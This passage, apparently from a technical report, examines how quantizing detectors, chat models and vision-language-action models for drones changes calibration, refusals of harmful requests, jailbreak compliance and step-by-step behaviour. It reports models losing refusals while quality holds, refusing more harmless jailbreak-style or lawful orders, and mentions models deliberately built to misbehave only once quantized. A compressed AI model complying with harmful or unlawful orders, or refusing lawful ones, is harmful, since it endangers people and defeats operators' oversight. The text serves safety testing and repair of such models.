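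| Network | Accuracy, full and 8-bit | AUC, full and 8-bit | F1, full and 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.0% and 66.5% | 0.80 and 0.75 | 66.9 and 63.0 |
| VGG-16-BN | 72.4% and 70.3% | 0.78 and 0.77 | 65.7 and 62.2 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69.5% and 68.5% | 0.78 and 0.72 | 65.1 and 51.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 71.7% and 65.3% | 0.77 and 0.73 | 61.3 and 23.7 |

For ViT-B/16, F1 fell sharply while AUC fell only slightly. The network still ranked most malignant cases above benign ones, but its scores had shifted relative to the cutoff. The size of the F1 drop is uncertain because the 8-bit F1 had a standard deviation of 22 points across only three training runs. Checking only accuracy would miss most of the decline in Wide ResNet-50, which lost one point of accuracy but almost 14 points of F1.

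### Refitting the threshold and the temperature

A developer can correct some of these changes without altering the weights, most simply by setting a new confidence threshold. To choose it, the developer runs the compressed detector on labeled images not used in training and looks for the threshold that gives the desired recall or false-alarm rate.

Suppose the images contain 200 vehicles. At a threshold of 0.50, the full model finds 180 of them and makes 20 false detections, while the compressed model finds 168 and makes 18. Lowering the compressed model's threshold to 0.45 brings it back to 180 vehicles, but with 26 false detections, six more than the full model. If compression had lowered all the scores without changing their order, the right threshold would have restored both numbers exactly. The six extra false detections occur because compression changed the ranking of some boxes, which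 adjusting the threshold cannot correct.

Temperature scaling adjusts a detector's scores to match the share of its detections that are correct. Many detectors compute a raw number z for each class and turn it into a score with the formula 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The developer divides z by a temperature T, chosen to make the match as close as possible. In the second invented case, the detector gives a score of 0.9 (z = 2.20) to boxes of which 80% are correct. A score of 0.8 corresponds to z = 1.39, so the developer sets T to 2.20/1.39, or about 1.58. The 20 false detections remain, but all the boxes now have a score of 0.8.

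Temperature scaling would not restore the detection of the vehicle that scored 0.48. A score of 0.50 corresponds to z = 0, so this vehicle's z is negative. Dividing it by any positive temperature leaves it negative, which keeps the score below 0.50. Restoring the detection would require a lower threshold or a positive offset added to z.

The two corrections also interact, so the developer should set the temperature first and then choose the threshold on the rescaled scores. With T = 1.58, a box needs an original score of about 0.79 to reach 0.70 after scaling. A drone that kept an old threshold of 0.70 would therefore ignore some boxes that it used to report.

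Both corrections have to use the compressed model's own outputs. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* found that the full model's logit scale generally no longer suited the model after post-training quantization. A logit scale is a multiplier learned in training that does the same job as dividing by a temperature. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* reports that Liu and colleagues successfully recalibrated quantized models in 2025, and cites this as a sign that the distortion is systematic, not random. A drone developer without labeled images could fit the temperature to the full model's outputs, as Khan and Tiwari did, by running both detectors on the ground on recorded flight video.

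A single temperature applies the same correction to every class and scene. If compression made a detector overconfident about trucks and underconfident about ambulances, one temperature could not correct both. Fitting a separate temperature for each class would require enough labeled images of ambulances. A temperature fitted on clear summer images may also be wrong in snow, because the scores can shift again.

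### Unfamiliar objects

No detector's training covers every object a drone will encounter. A detector trained on military vehicles may give a combine harvester the closest label it has. To guard against this, developers can treat a low top confidence score as a sign that the object is unfamiliar, and have the system ignore the object or refer it to a person.

Compression can weaken this safeguard by raising scores, so that the harvester may pass the test as an armored vehicle, or by lowering them, so that the software sets aside familiar targets too. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* measured a narrower gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, which is harder to repair. A temperature can spread the scores out again, but if the harvester now scores higher than a real armored vehicle, it will still do so afterward. Flips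 were also more common on unfamiliar questions in Khan and Tiwari's tests, so a threshold fitted only on familiar objects may fail on unfamiliar ones, where the safeguard matters most.

Comparing the 8-bit model with the full model can expose some of these errors before a flight. Kotla and Gomez measured how closely the two versions' probabilities agreed on each image. For ViT-B/16, accuracy was 31 points lower in the quarter of images with the least agreement than in the rest. When they sorted the images by the 8-bit network's own confidence instead, the gap was 18 points. Where the two versions disagreed most, they had given opposite answers to a two-option question, and the full network was right 74.5% of the time and the 8-bit network the other 25.5%. The method needs the full model but no labels, so a developer could use it on recorded images but not on most drones in flight.

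### What an operator loses

An operator learns in training how far to trust a score. If the training used the full model, a score of 0.9 meant that the detector was right nine times out of ten. Suppose the operator later reviews 200 such detections from the compressed detector in the second invented case. The operator expects 20 mistakes, but there are 40. The screen looks the same as it did in training, so the operator can discover the change only by checking what the targets really were, which may be impossible for many of them in a war.

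When scores are too low, an operator who has learned to ignore anything below 0.6 will miss real vehicles, including ones that threaten friendly troops. Frequent false alarms can also lead people to stop using a system altogether. *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* notes that drivers switch off warning systems for this reason.

Operators also can't directly compare scores from drones that carry different compressed versions of the same detector, because a 0.8 from one may be as reliable as a 0.9 from another. Recalibrating each version so that its scores match its measured hit rate would make them comparable again, at least in the conditions the developer tested. If operators see raw scores instead, operator training needs to use the version that is on the drone. On a drone without a link to an operator, the software applies the threshold and nobody can question the score.

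## Refusal and other safety behavior in compressed language models

Compression can also change which requests a language model refuses. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests and usually test this on the full model. After quantization, the model may refuse less often, more often, or equally often but on different requests. Engineers mostly test whether a compressed model is still useful, so they can miss these changes.

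### Why rounding can change a refusal

Each token a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the first few tokens of a reply strongly affect the rest. A reply that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal, and one that opens by introducing an answer usually gives it. According to *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, refusal depends on a few directions in the activations (weighted combinations of them), concentrated in the earliest tokens of the reply.

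Suppose the full model gives a refusing first word a probability of 0.51 and a compliant one 0.47, and rounding changes these to 0.48 and 0.50. Software that always picks the most probable token will now begin a compliant reply, and the rest of the answer will change too, whereas the same kind of flip near a tie in a classifier would change only one label. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites supporting evidence from Razan and Shivam, who found that 4-bit rounding broke the full model's weakest refusals.

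Developers also add refusal late, by training a model on people's preferences between answers after it has learned to predict text. If this further training moves a weight by less than the distance between allowed values, rounding can erase the change. In the earlier four-weight example, the 4-bit scale was 0.114, so a weight that safety training moved from 0.050 to 0.056 would round to zero both before and after. Rounding can also exaggerate a change, so that a move from 0.056 to 0.058 would become a move from zero to 0.114. This mechanism is plausible, but the studies below do not show that it caused the changes they measured.

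The usual quantization methods don't specifically protect refusals. GPTQ and AWQ minimize reconstruction error, and an error that turns a refusal into compliance adds no more to that measure than an equally large error that replaces one harmless word with another.

### Refusal lost while quality held

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format from six open models with about 1 to 7 billion weights. Kadadekar gave the models ordinary tasks, such as summarizing and writing code, and harmful requests that they should refuse. Kadadekar then compared 45 compressed versions with a baseline, which was the 16-bit model if available and otherwise the least compressed version.

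In nine of the builds, quality stayed within two points of the baseline or improved, while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Of the 11 builds that used AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits, seven followed this pattern. Two others lost both quality and refusal, and an ordinary quality test would catch those two.

| Format | Builds compared | Quality held but refusal fell | Largest change in refusal (AI judge) |
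|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K (6-bit) | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M (5-bit) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S (3-bit) | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K (2-bit) | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The drops of 12 to 68 points and the last column come from different measures of refusal, so they are not directly comparable. Kadadekar counted refusals both by matching text patterns and by asking an AI judge, and for one build the two counts differed by 65 points. The formats still differed widely on the AI judge's scores alone, where no 8-bit build moved by more than 2.6 points but the worst AWQ and GPTQ builds moved by more than 50.

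A careful tester would have noticed something odd about some of the nine builds. When GPTQ compressed Llama 3.2 1B, refusal fell by 68.2 points, but BERTScore, which compares a model's text with a reference answer, rose by 8.5. A rise that large is a sign that the model had changed. GPTQ also reduced refusal in Llama 3.2 3B, by 20.9 points, but BERTScore did not change, so it would not have alerted the tester.

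Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of a quality measure and a safety measure. In every pair, the two measures rose and fell together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others, so a tester could not rely on any of these quality measures to track safety across models.

Kadadekar worked alone, tested no model above the 7-billion-parameter class, and sent each model single requests in English. AI models judged the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 relabeled 11,470 of them and agreed with the first judge on 89.9%, and its labels did not change the category of any of the nine builds. That makes an error by one judge less likely, but two AI judges can make the same mistakes, and no people checked their labels.

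### A screen based on the wording of refusals

Kadadekar noticed that the wording of refusals changed in the builds that lost many of them. The openings became more varied, and replies that resembled refusals became longer. The *Refusal Template Stability Index* uses this pattern to decide which compressed models need a full safety test. It compares four features with the baseline: the share of refusals with the most common opening, the number of different openings relative to the number of refusals, how evenly the refusals are spread among those openings, and their average length. The score is

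RTSI = Σ wᵢφᵢ,

where φᵢ is the size of the change in feature i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and wᵢ is larger for features that tracked lost refusals more closely. For Llama 3.2 1B under GPTQ, the share of the most common opening fell by about 34 points, the average refusal grew by 68 tokens, and the score was 0.43.

Kadadekar treated scores below 0.10 as low risk. This cutoff cleared 23 of the 45 compressed builds and sent all nine problem builds, plus one borderline case, to direct testing. But with only ten such cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of dangerous builds the screen catches extends down to 72%.

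The features, weights and cutoff all came from the same set of builds, so the screen would need recalibrating for other models. It also requires replies to harmful requests from both versions, and collecting these is already much of the work of a direct test. Comparing the two refusal rates alone caught eight of the ten cases. The screen can help testers decide where to look first, but a model with a low score may still be unsafe.

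### A 4-bit model that refused more

Kaya found the opposite change in one of three chat models, which complied with fewer jailbreak prompts in its 4-bit version. The models had 3 to 4 billion weights, and Kaya tested them on 400 prompts kept out of earlier trials. The 16-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 180 prompts (45.0%) and the 4-bit version with 139 (34.8%). Only the 16-bit version complied on 54 prompts, and only the 4-bit version on 13. The other two models showed no clear change in this test, but in a separate test of how easily refusal could be bypassed, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content more often than the original.

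Fewer jailbreaks succeeded against 4-bit Llama, but compression had apparently made the model more sensitive to how a request was phrased without making it better at recognizing harm. The model also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5% before compression, while its refusal rate on 250 plainly worded safe requests barely changed. The evidence on harmless requests is weaker than the main result because only 210 of them were jailbreak-style and Kaya had not registered that comparison in advance.

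Kaya's 8-bit versions served as a control. In the bypass test, they changed the judge's label on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts, depending on the model, but no model's overall rate moved by more than 1.2 points. Running the same 16-bit weights again on 100 prompts gave identical text, so the changes came from the 8-bit rounding and not from randomness in the software. Changed answers on individual prompts are therefore weak evidence that quantization has made a model safer or more dangerous overall. A tester needs to see the rate move by more than it does at 8 bits. On the jailbreak prompts, Llama's rate moved by 1.3 points at 8 bits and 10.3 points at 4 bits.

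The study's judge was itself a 4-bit model, and Kaya cut replies off after 128 tokens, but neither seems to explain the drop in Llama. There was also a drop, of 7.2 points, when a second AI judge classified each reply as safe or unsafe. Tripling the length limit on a sample of 150 prompts did not change the difference.

### The pattern of the errors

A 4-bit model differs from its original by a specific set of rounding errors. To test whether any errors of that size would have made Llama refuse more, Kaya built models with altered errors and gave them the same jailbreak prompts.

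In the four-weight example, rounding to 4 bits changed the weights by +0.033, +0.006, −0.050 and 0, and the sum fell from +0.026 to −0.053. If the two largest errors are swapped, the total amount of error stays the same, but the sum becomes +0.030 and the decision is the same as before rounding. If every error changes sign instead, the sum rises to +0.105.

| Change to the weights of Llama 3.2 3B | Change in compliance with jailbreaks |
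|---|---|
| Real 4-bit errors | −10.3 points |
| Errors shuffled within groups, three versions | −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 |
| Random noise of the same size, three versions | +6.5, +0.3 and +0.8 |
| Real errors with signs reversed | +3.7 |
| Real errors halved | −5.8 |
| Real errors doubled | −17.8 |

The six shuffled and random versions averaged −1.1 points, close to zero. The change also grew with the size of the real errors, and the estimated change reversed direction when the errors did. Kaya concludes that the change depends on the specific rounding errors, not only on their size.

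That conclusion is reasonable but rests on few versions. The three shuffled versions averaged about −4.8 points, nearly half the real 4-bit model's shift, and the random versions brought the overall average closer to zero. Many errors with similar values may therefore produce some of Llama's tendency to refuse more. The reversed version's shift of +3.7 points, taken alone, could also be due to chance, although it differed clearly from the real 4-bit model's.

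The version with halved errors matters most for testing. It predicted harmless text almost as well as the original, and Kaya considers the difference too small for a perplexity check to detect. But its rate of complying with jailbreaks was already 5.8 points lower.

Researchers have not yet found a measurement inside the model that can replace testing its replies. Kadadekar found that the activation direction associated with refusal stayed almost the same in every 4-bit model examined, including those that lost most of their refusals. The neurons most associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was equally true of builds that kept their refusals. Kaya found that the real errors moved both affected models along the refusal direction as expected, but other builds moved the same way without any change in behavior.

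### How two studies can disagree about one model

Both researchers tested Llama 3.2 3B. In the table, a fall in refusal means the model became more permissive, and a fall in compliance means it became less permissive.

| 4-bit format | Change in refusal, Kadadekar | Change in compliance with jailbreaks, Kaya |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ | −22.7 points | +1.0 (no clear change) |
| GPTQ | −20.9 | −5.2 |
| Q4_K_M | at most 2.7 either way | +2.5 (no clear change) |
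| Kaya's default format | – | −10.3 |
| MXFP4 | – | −16.0 |

Kadadekar and Kaya agree about Q4_K_M but disagree about AWQ and GPTQ. This may be because the same method can produce different compressed models. Kadadekar made the AWQ and GPTQ versions with AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ, while Kaya used MLX, Apple's machine-learning software. Different software, calibration text and settings produce different rounding errors. If the pattern of those errors determines the direction of the shift, two AWQ versions of Llama can behave differently. Conversions can also fail outright, as Kaya's GPTQ conversion of Qwen2.5-3B did.

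The prompts differed too. Kadadekar's refusal test used openly harmful requests, most of which a well-trained model refuses, so compression could remove many refusals but add few. The original Llama already complied with 45% of Kaya's jailbreaks, so compliance could easily rise or fall. Kaya also tested Llama's default 4-bit version on openly harmful requests, and compliance fell from 6.4% to 4.4%, so the choice of prompts did not reverse the result for that version. Kaya did not test the AWQ and GPTQ versions on such requests, so the prompts may still explain part of the disagreement.

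The two studies also counted different things. If a reply contains a disclaimer but still gives the harmful content, a test that looks for refusal phrases may score it differently from one that checks whether the model did what the user wanted. An integrator therefore can't rely on a published result for the same model and bit width to determine whether a particular file is safe.

### Other methods, temperatures and languages

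In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) also found that the safest method depends on the model. According to Kaya's summary, their audit covers 66 quantized variants. One of their tests used 1,067 difficult questions and an AI judge whose labels matched human labels 92% of the time. The table gives the share of safe answers.

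| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |

QUIK, which leaves the most important weights unrounded, was the safest of the three for Llama and the least safe for Mistral.

Kharinaev and colleagues also had five language experts grade answers from several versions of Llama. A 2-bit version gave safe answers 78.8% of the time, versus 90.6% for the full model. About half of the drop came from unsafe content, and nearly all the rest came from gibberish or repetition. A single safety score can combine these failures, although only the unsafe content would help someone carry out a harmful request.

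A multiple-choice safety test failed to detect that a model had stopped refusing harmful requests. The researchers included a version of Llama that others had altered to stop it refusing. It scored 73.9% on the test, the same as the original, but the experts judged only 58.7% of its written answers safe. Recognizing a safe answer and declining a harmful request are separate abilities, so testers have to measure refusal directly.

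Prasad and Pal (2026) report the most reassuring results in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They collected about 322,000 responses from nine models at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. For seven of the nine, the success rate of attacks stayed the same or fell with 4-bit rounding. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest at baseline, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Not every AWQ model therefore shows the large losses that Kadadekar found.

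Prasad and Pal also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how often software picks a less probable token. At the highest setting, one measure of unstable safety decisions reached 53.0% among vulnerable models, even where the average success rate of attacks changed only modestly. Quantization and temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects. An integrator can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, but this will not undo any changes quantization has made to refusals.

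Refusal tests in English may miss weaker refusal in other languages. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested safety in English, Korean and Arabic and found that it deteriorated more outside English. Quantization methods that compute activation ranges for each input were more stable than those that fix the ranges beforehand. An army that gives orders in another language would need to test refusal in that language.

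Their results on social bias are mixed, although they conclude that quantization consistently degrades fairness. On a test of stereotyped associations, all five quantized versions of Qwen 2.5 7B had a better combined score than the full model. On a test of whether a model judges comments fairly when they mention identity groups, the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B hardly changed. Gemma 7B fell from 0.487 to 0.412 with AWQ, but guessing would be expected to score 0.5, so even the full Gemma showed little ability on this test.

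Quantization-aware training, which simulates rounding during training, may preserve accuracy but weaken refusal. Al Hakim and colleagues summarize earlier studies, including one by Kharinaev and colleagues, as finding that this method tends to weaken safety behavior more consistently than rounding a finished model does. It involves further training, which can weaken refusals on its own. *Q-resafe* (2025) adds that the data used during quantization can introduce safety risks, so engineers should check its content as well as its effect on accuracy.

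### When only the attention cache is compressed

Rounding a language model's attention cache can make the model lose refusals, even if its weights aren't rounded. The attention cache, or KV cache, stores two vectors per layer, called a key and a value, for each token the model has read or written, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for the next token. In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, each token takes 32 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes, or about 131 kilobytes, at 16 bits. A context of 8,000 tokens takes about 1.05 GB, a large part of the memory left on an 8 GB board after the weights are loaded. At 4 bits, it would take about 0.26 GB.

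A companion paper, *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026), tested 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, rounding the cache but leaving the weights at 16 bits. It measured the share of the full model's refusals that turned into compliance. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B complied with 15.2% of the requests it had originally refused, although its perplexity rose only 3%. This measure ignores new refusals, so unlike Kaya's, it does not show the net shift.

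With a 4-bit cache, Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.8% of its refusals, while Qwen 2.5 7B lost 90.3%. Qwen's perplexity also rose enormously, so an ordinary perplexity test would have caught the failure. Gemma 2 9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits, so a model that keeps its refusals at one setting may lose most of them at the next one down.

Storing the cache in 8 bits sometimes reduced refusals too. In vLLM, a common program for running language models on servers, Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit floating-point cache format and 7.1% with a more precise one. In a simulation with evenly spaced 8-bit values, it lost 0.2%. Kadadekar and Kaya found small changes at 8 bits when they rounded the weights, so an integrator who also compresses the cache has to test that separately.

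Xu and colleagues trace many of the losses to outliers, which stretch a shared scale in the cache as they do among weights. If a channel that carries refusal shares a 4-bit scale with one whose range is 16 times as wide, rounding erases most of the refusal channel's variation. The damage can be hard to see in perplexity, which reflects all the channels together.

At very low precision, a model can start complying with unsafe requests while also refusing safe ones. With a 2-bit cache, Yi 1.5 9B largely stopped distinguishing between the two. It complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, and its refusals of safe requests rose from 2.0% to 85.2%.

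### Repairs

Xu and colleagues use a diagnostic test to choose how to repair the cache. They round one layer at a time to find which ones cause refusals to fail, then check whether giving each channel its own scale prevents those failures. If it does, and the damage is not spread over many layers, a separate scale for each group of 64 channels is usually enough. Otherwise, they keep some layers at 16 bits. The procedure takes about 35 minutes on a data-center processor and needs no retraining.

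| Model | Bits in cache | Repair | Refusals lost before and after | Extra cache memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | First two layers at 16 bits | 90.3% and 1.9% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | Scale for each 64 channels | 91.8% and 2.7% | about 3% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3 | Scale for each 64 channels | 51.6% and 7.6% | about 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% and 6.9% | 47% |
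| Mistral 7B | 4 | Scale for each 64 channels | 15.2% and 7.3% | about 3% |

Across the eight models with substantial losses, the repairs recovered between 52.0% and 97.8% of the lost refusals. The wrong repair can have almost no effect, as when finer scales left Qwen's loss at 88.2%. Even with the right repair, Mistral complied with 7.3% of the requests it had previously refused, so each repaired model still needs to be tested.

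Other repairs act on the weights. Critical weight protection, the method of Al Hakim and colleagues, leaves the weights that matter most for safety and fairness at 16 bits. For safety, it scores each weight as

SafeScore = I_safe − β·I_gen,

where I_safe and I_gen are the average squared gradients on harmful requests and on ordinary instructions, and β sets how much general ability counts. A weight with an I_safe of 0.9 and an I_gen of 0.2 scores 0.7 when β is 1. One with the same I_safe and an I_gen of 0.8 scores only 0.1, because it matters almost as much for everything else. The method adds a similar score for fairness and protects the weights with the highest totals.

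Al Hakim and colleagues report that keeping some weights at 16 bits reduces the damage quantization does to safety and fairness, without retraining. Protecting 1% of a 10-billion-weight model this way would add about 0.14 GB to a 4.5-bit file, not counting the record of which weights are protected. Speed may be the larger obstacle on a drone, since chips have difficulty processing a mix of 4-bit and 16-bit weights efficiently.

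*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) changes the quantizer's objective by using a contrastive loss, which is lower when the model stays close to one reference and far from another. This loss can penalize rounding choices that ordinary reconstruction error would accept. *Q-realign* (2026) combines quantization with realignment, which is meant to restore safe behavior. Kadadekar did not test either method, but argues that developers should check such methods by measuring refusal directly rather than quality.

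These repairs address accidental damage, but someone can also deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized.

### Lost refusals and refused orders

All these studies used civilian models, so any conclusions about weapons are inferences. Suppose a developer confirms that a full-size mission-planning model refuses to plan an attack on a hospital, and an integrator then compresses the model to fit on a drone. The compressed version might plan the attack but still plan routes and summarize reports as well as before, so tests of those skills would not reveal that it had stopped refusing.

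The danger depends on what other checks there are between the order and the attack. A separate program that checks coordinates against a list of protected sites would still work, because it doesn't use the planner's weights. Kaya points out that anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safety training directly, so refusal offers little protection against an enemy who captures the drone and can read the file. Losing the refusal matters most when the drone's own side gives an unlawful or mistaken order and no other check stops it.

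Compression could also make a model refuse lawful orders. These orders mention weapons, targets and killing, so they may resemble the requests that a model with civilian safety training learned to decline. In Kaya's tests, the harmless requests that Llama refused only after 4-bit quantization were phrased like forbidden ones. A military developer may have retrained the model to accept lawful orders, but rounding could partly undo that training, just as it might undo training to refuse. If the drone has lost its link, nobody can rephrase an order that its model has refused, including an order to protect friendly troops or break off an attack.

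A compressed model can accept more prohibited orders and refuse more lawful ones than the full model, yet have the same overall refusal rate. Suppose a tester gives both models 200 prohibited orders and 200 lawful ones. The full model refuses 190 prohibited orders and 10 lawful ones, while the compressed model refuses 175 prohibited orders and 25 lawful ones. Both refuse half of the 400 orders, but the compressed model accepts 15 more prohibited orders and refuses 15 more lawful ones.

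## Vision-language models that choose actions step by step

A vision-language-action model takes a camera frame and an instruction, such as "fly to the white tower", and outputs waypoints for a drone or movements for a robot arm, whereas a detector only identifies what is in the frame. After the machine moves, the model runs again on a new frame. If compression changes one output, the next frame may be one that the full model would never have received. A language model that plans missions, as in Scout AI's system, is in a similar loop when it receives the result of one step before choosing the next.

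Models of this kind already run on small computers to fly drones. *OpenFlyV2* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) put a model with a billion weights on a DJI M30T drone, where a Jetson Orin NX computed 12 waypoints at a time, ten times a second. The drone followed its instructions to the right landmark in 48 of 100 flights. In *VLN on the Fly* (2026), a quantized model with 2 billion weights located a named object for a separate flight planner, and 13 of 15 flights reached it. Each success rate comes from a single version of a model, so neither shows how compression changed the model's behavior. The studies that compare versions mostly use robot arms, so applying their results to drones is an inference.

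### How a robot drifts into unfamiliar situations

*Quantizing in the Loop* (Chen, Chamadol and colleagues, 2026) describes one simulated failure in detail. The full model opened a middle drawer after running 19 times. A 2-bit version started from the same position but reached for the upper drawer and stalled. The middle drawer was still closed after the 2-bit version had run 38 times.

Chen and colleagues attribute such failures partly to the calibration data, which usually come from human demonstrations of the task. Suppose part of the network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is always close to zero in the demonstrations. A quantizer that minimizes the error on this data can round w₂ very coarsely. If w₂ is wrong by 0.2 and x₂ is 0.01, the output is wrong by only 0.002. But if a slightly wrong movement takes the arm somewhere x₂ is 1, the error becomes 0.2, which can push the arm farther off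 course. Chen and colleagues call this quantization drift.

In use, the network's inputs differed from those in the calibration data. Situations that the 2-bit model itself had caused accounted for 45% of this difference in the language model and up to 83% in parts of the action head, the layers that turn the model's internal representation into movements. Changes in lighting and viewpoint explained the rest.

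A test on recorded inputs can still find badly damaged models. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *VLAQuantBench*, replayed 20 recorded runs through several quantized versions of a model called π0.5. One version had an average action error of 0.514 in the replay and completed 7.0% of its tasks when it controlled the simulated arm. Another had an error of 0.390 and completed 70.5%. But the recordings came from the full model, so the replay could not test how either version would act in situations caused by its own errors.

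### One changed step in a hundred

Suppose compression changes the decision on 1% of steps, independently at each step. The chance that a 100-step mission has no changed decisions is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of missions have at least one. If compression changes 0.1% of decisions, about 10% of missions are affected, and if it changes 5%, over 99% are.

Rounding slightly changes almost every output of a model that produces continuous waypoints, so a "changed decision" has to mean a difference large enough to matter, such as a drone passing a building on the left instead of the right.

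Errors at different steps are unlikely to be independent. Near-ties between actions occur mostly in ambiguous scenes, and consecutive camera frames look alike, so a quantized model that chooses a different action from the original on one frame will often do so on the next. The rounding errors in the model's weights are also the same at every step. When Chen and colleagues gave a full model and its 2-bit version identical inputs, the signal reaching the 2-bit version's action head was shifted by nearly the same amount in all 19 runs of the model.

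Clustering lowers the share of missions affected. If a tenth of 100-step missions have ten changed steps each and the others have none, the average is still 1% of steps, but only 10% of missions contain a change. Drift can make further changes more likely after the first, but it can't affect the chance of the first, because until then the full and compressed models are in the same situation. A developer can therefore estimate the chance of a first change from recordings of the full model, provided they resemble real missions, but can learn little from them about what happens afterward.

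Many changed steps do no harm, because different routes can lead to the same place and the model can correct its course. *DyQ-VLA* (2026) added the same error to a robot's movement at different points in a task. The robot recovered in one run and failed in another, and the direction of the error also affected the outcome. A developer therefore can't work out a failure rate from the 63% without running whole missions.

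### Calibrating on the model's own outputs

A model that answers in text also forms a loop, because each word it writes becomes part of its next input. Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future*, studied this loop in models that answer questions about images. They quantized Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations by two existing methods. After the full and quantized models first chose different tokens, their probabilities differed more than when both models continued from the same text. The difference was 2.84 times as large with one method and 3.91 times as large with the other.

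Calibrating on text generated by the quantized model, instead of on fixed examples, reduced the difference on such text by 31% and 43%. This alone did not produce a better model. When Fan and colleagues weighted every step of the model's own answers equally, the first changed token came 3.54 tokens later, but accuracy fell by about 2.5 points.

They then examined which changed tokens mattered. The two models preferred different next tokens at 185 of 767 positions (24.1%). Of those, 39 (5.1% of all positions) also ranked in the top fifth for how far the two possible continuations diverged. About 37 would be expected if disagreement and divergence were unrelated. This suggests that disagreement between the models hardly predicts which choices will matter later. The other changes weren't necessarily harmless, because the top fifth is a relative cutoff.

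Their remedy, ONPTQ, lets the quantized model write answers, finds positions where its margin has shrunk, and tries both competing tokens for four steps to see how far the continuations diverge. Each position gets a risk score,

r = e(1 + λA) + ηj,

where e is the loss of margin, A is the divergence between the continuations, and j is the current difference between the two models' probabilities. Fan and colleagues set λ and η to 1. If the margin falls from 2.0 to 0.5, e is 1.5. With j = 0.1, the score is 1.6 if the continuations are identical and 2.2 if A is 0.4. ONPTQ recalibrates on the 256 riskiest positions while keeping the model close to the original on the fixed examples. It then collects new answers and repeats the process once, because the risky positions move. Only 2.7% of those it selected in the first round appeared again, with exactly the same preceding text, in the second.

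With 4-bit weights and 6-bit activations, ONPTQ gave Qwen3-VL-8B an average accuracy of 73.4% on five tests, compared with 71.6% for the best other method and 76.6% for the full model. Fan and colleagues also counted how many answers flipped between right and wrong on two sets of multiple-choice questions with images, using 2,017 questions from ScienceQA-IMG and 900 from MMMU. ONPTQ produced fewer flips than the other methods in all three comparisons, each based on a single run. At the same 4-bit and 6-bit setting, MMMU accuracy still fell from 51.6% to 48.8%, so at least 25 answers went from right to wrong.

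The evidence for the full risk score is weaker than the evidence for looking ahead. At the 39 positions that met both conditions, the original quantized model reversed the full model's preference 27 times, and ONPTQ reversed it 21 times. A simpler version that selected positions only by how much the continuations diverged reversed it 17 times.

Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with robots. A 2-bit model calibrated on demonstrations succeeded 55.9% of the time. Adding situations from the model's own runs lowered this to 54.8%, but also varying the lighting and image cropping raised it to 57.5%. Further training to match the signals that the action head reads raised it to 60.4%, close to the full model's 61.8%. A drone developer could collect the compressed model's own situations in a flight simulator, but should probably add them to the ordinary calibration data rather than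 replace that data with them.

### Success rates at full and reduced precision

Xu, Jin and colleagues ran 94,574 simulated episodes in all. They quantized the models by rounding to the nearest value, without calibration data. The table shows their results for four models on LIBERO-Goal, a set of tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Each result is based on 200 episodes (190 for X-VLA).

| Model | Full | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights and activations | 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations | 4-bit weights and activations |
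|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.0% | 96.0% | 96.5% | 97.0% | 96.5% | 0% |
| π0 | 84.5% | 83.0% | 79.0% | 81.0% | 79.0% | 58.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.0% | 97.5% | 82.0% | 13.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 97.4% | 96.3% | 96.8% | 96.3% | 97.9% | 0% |

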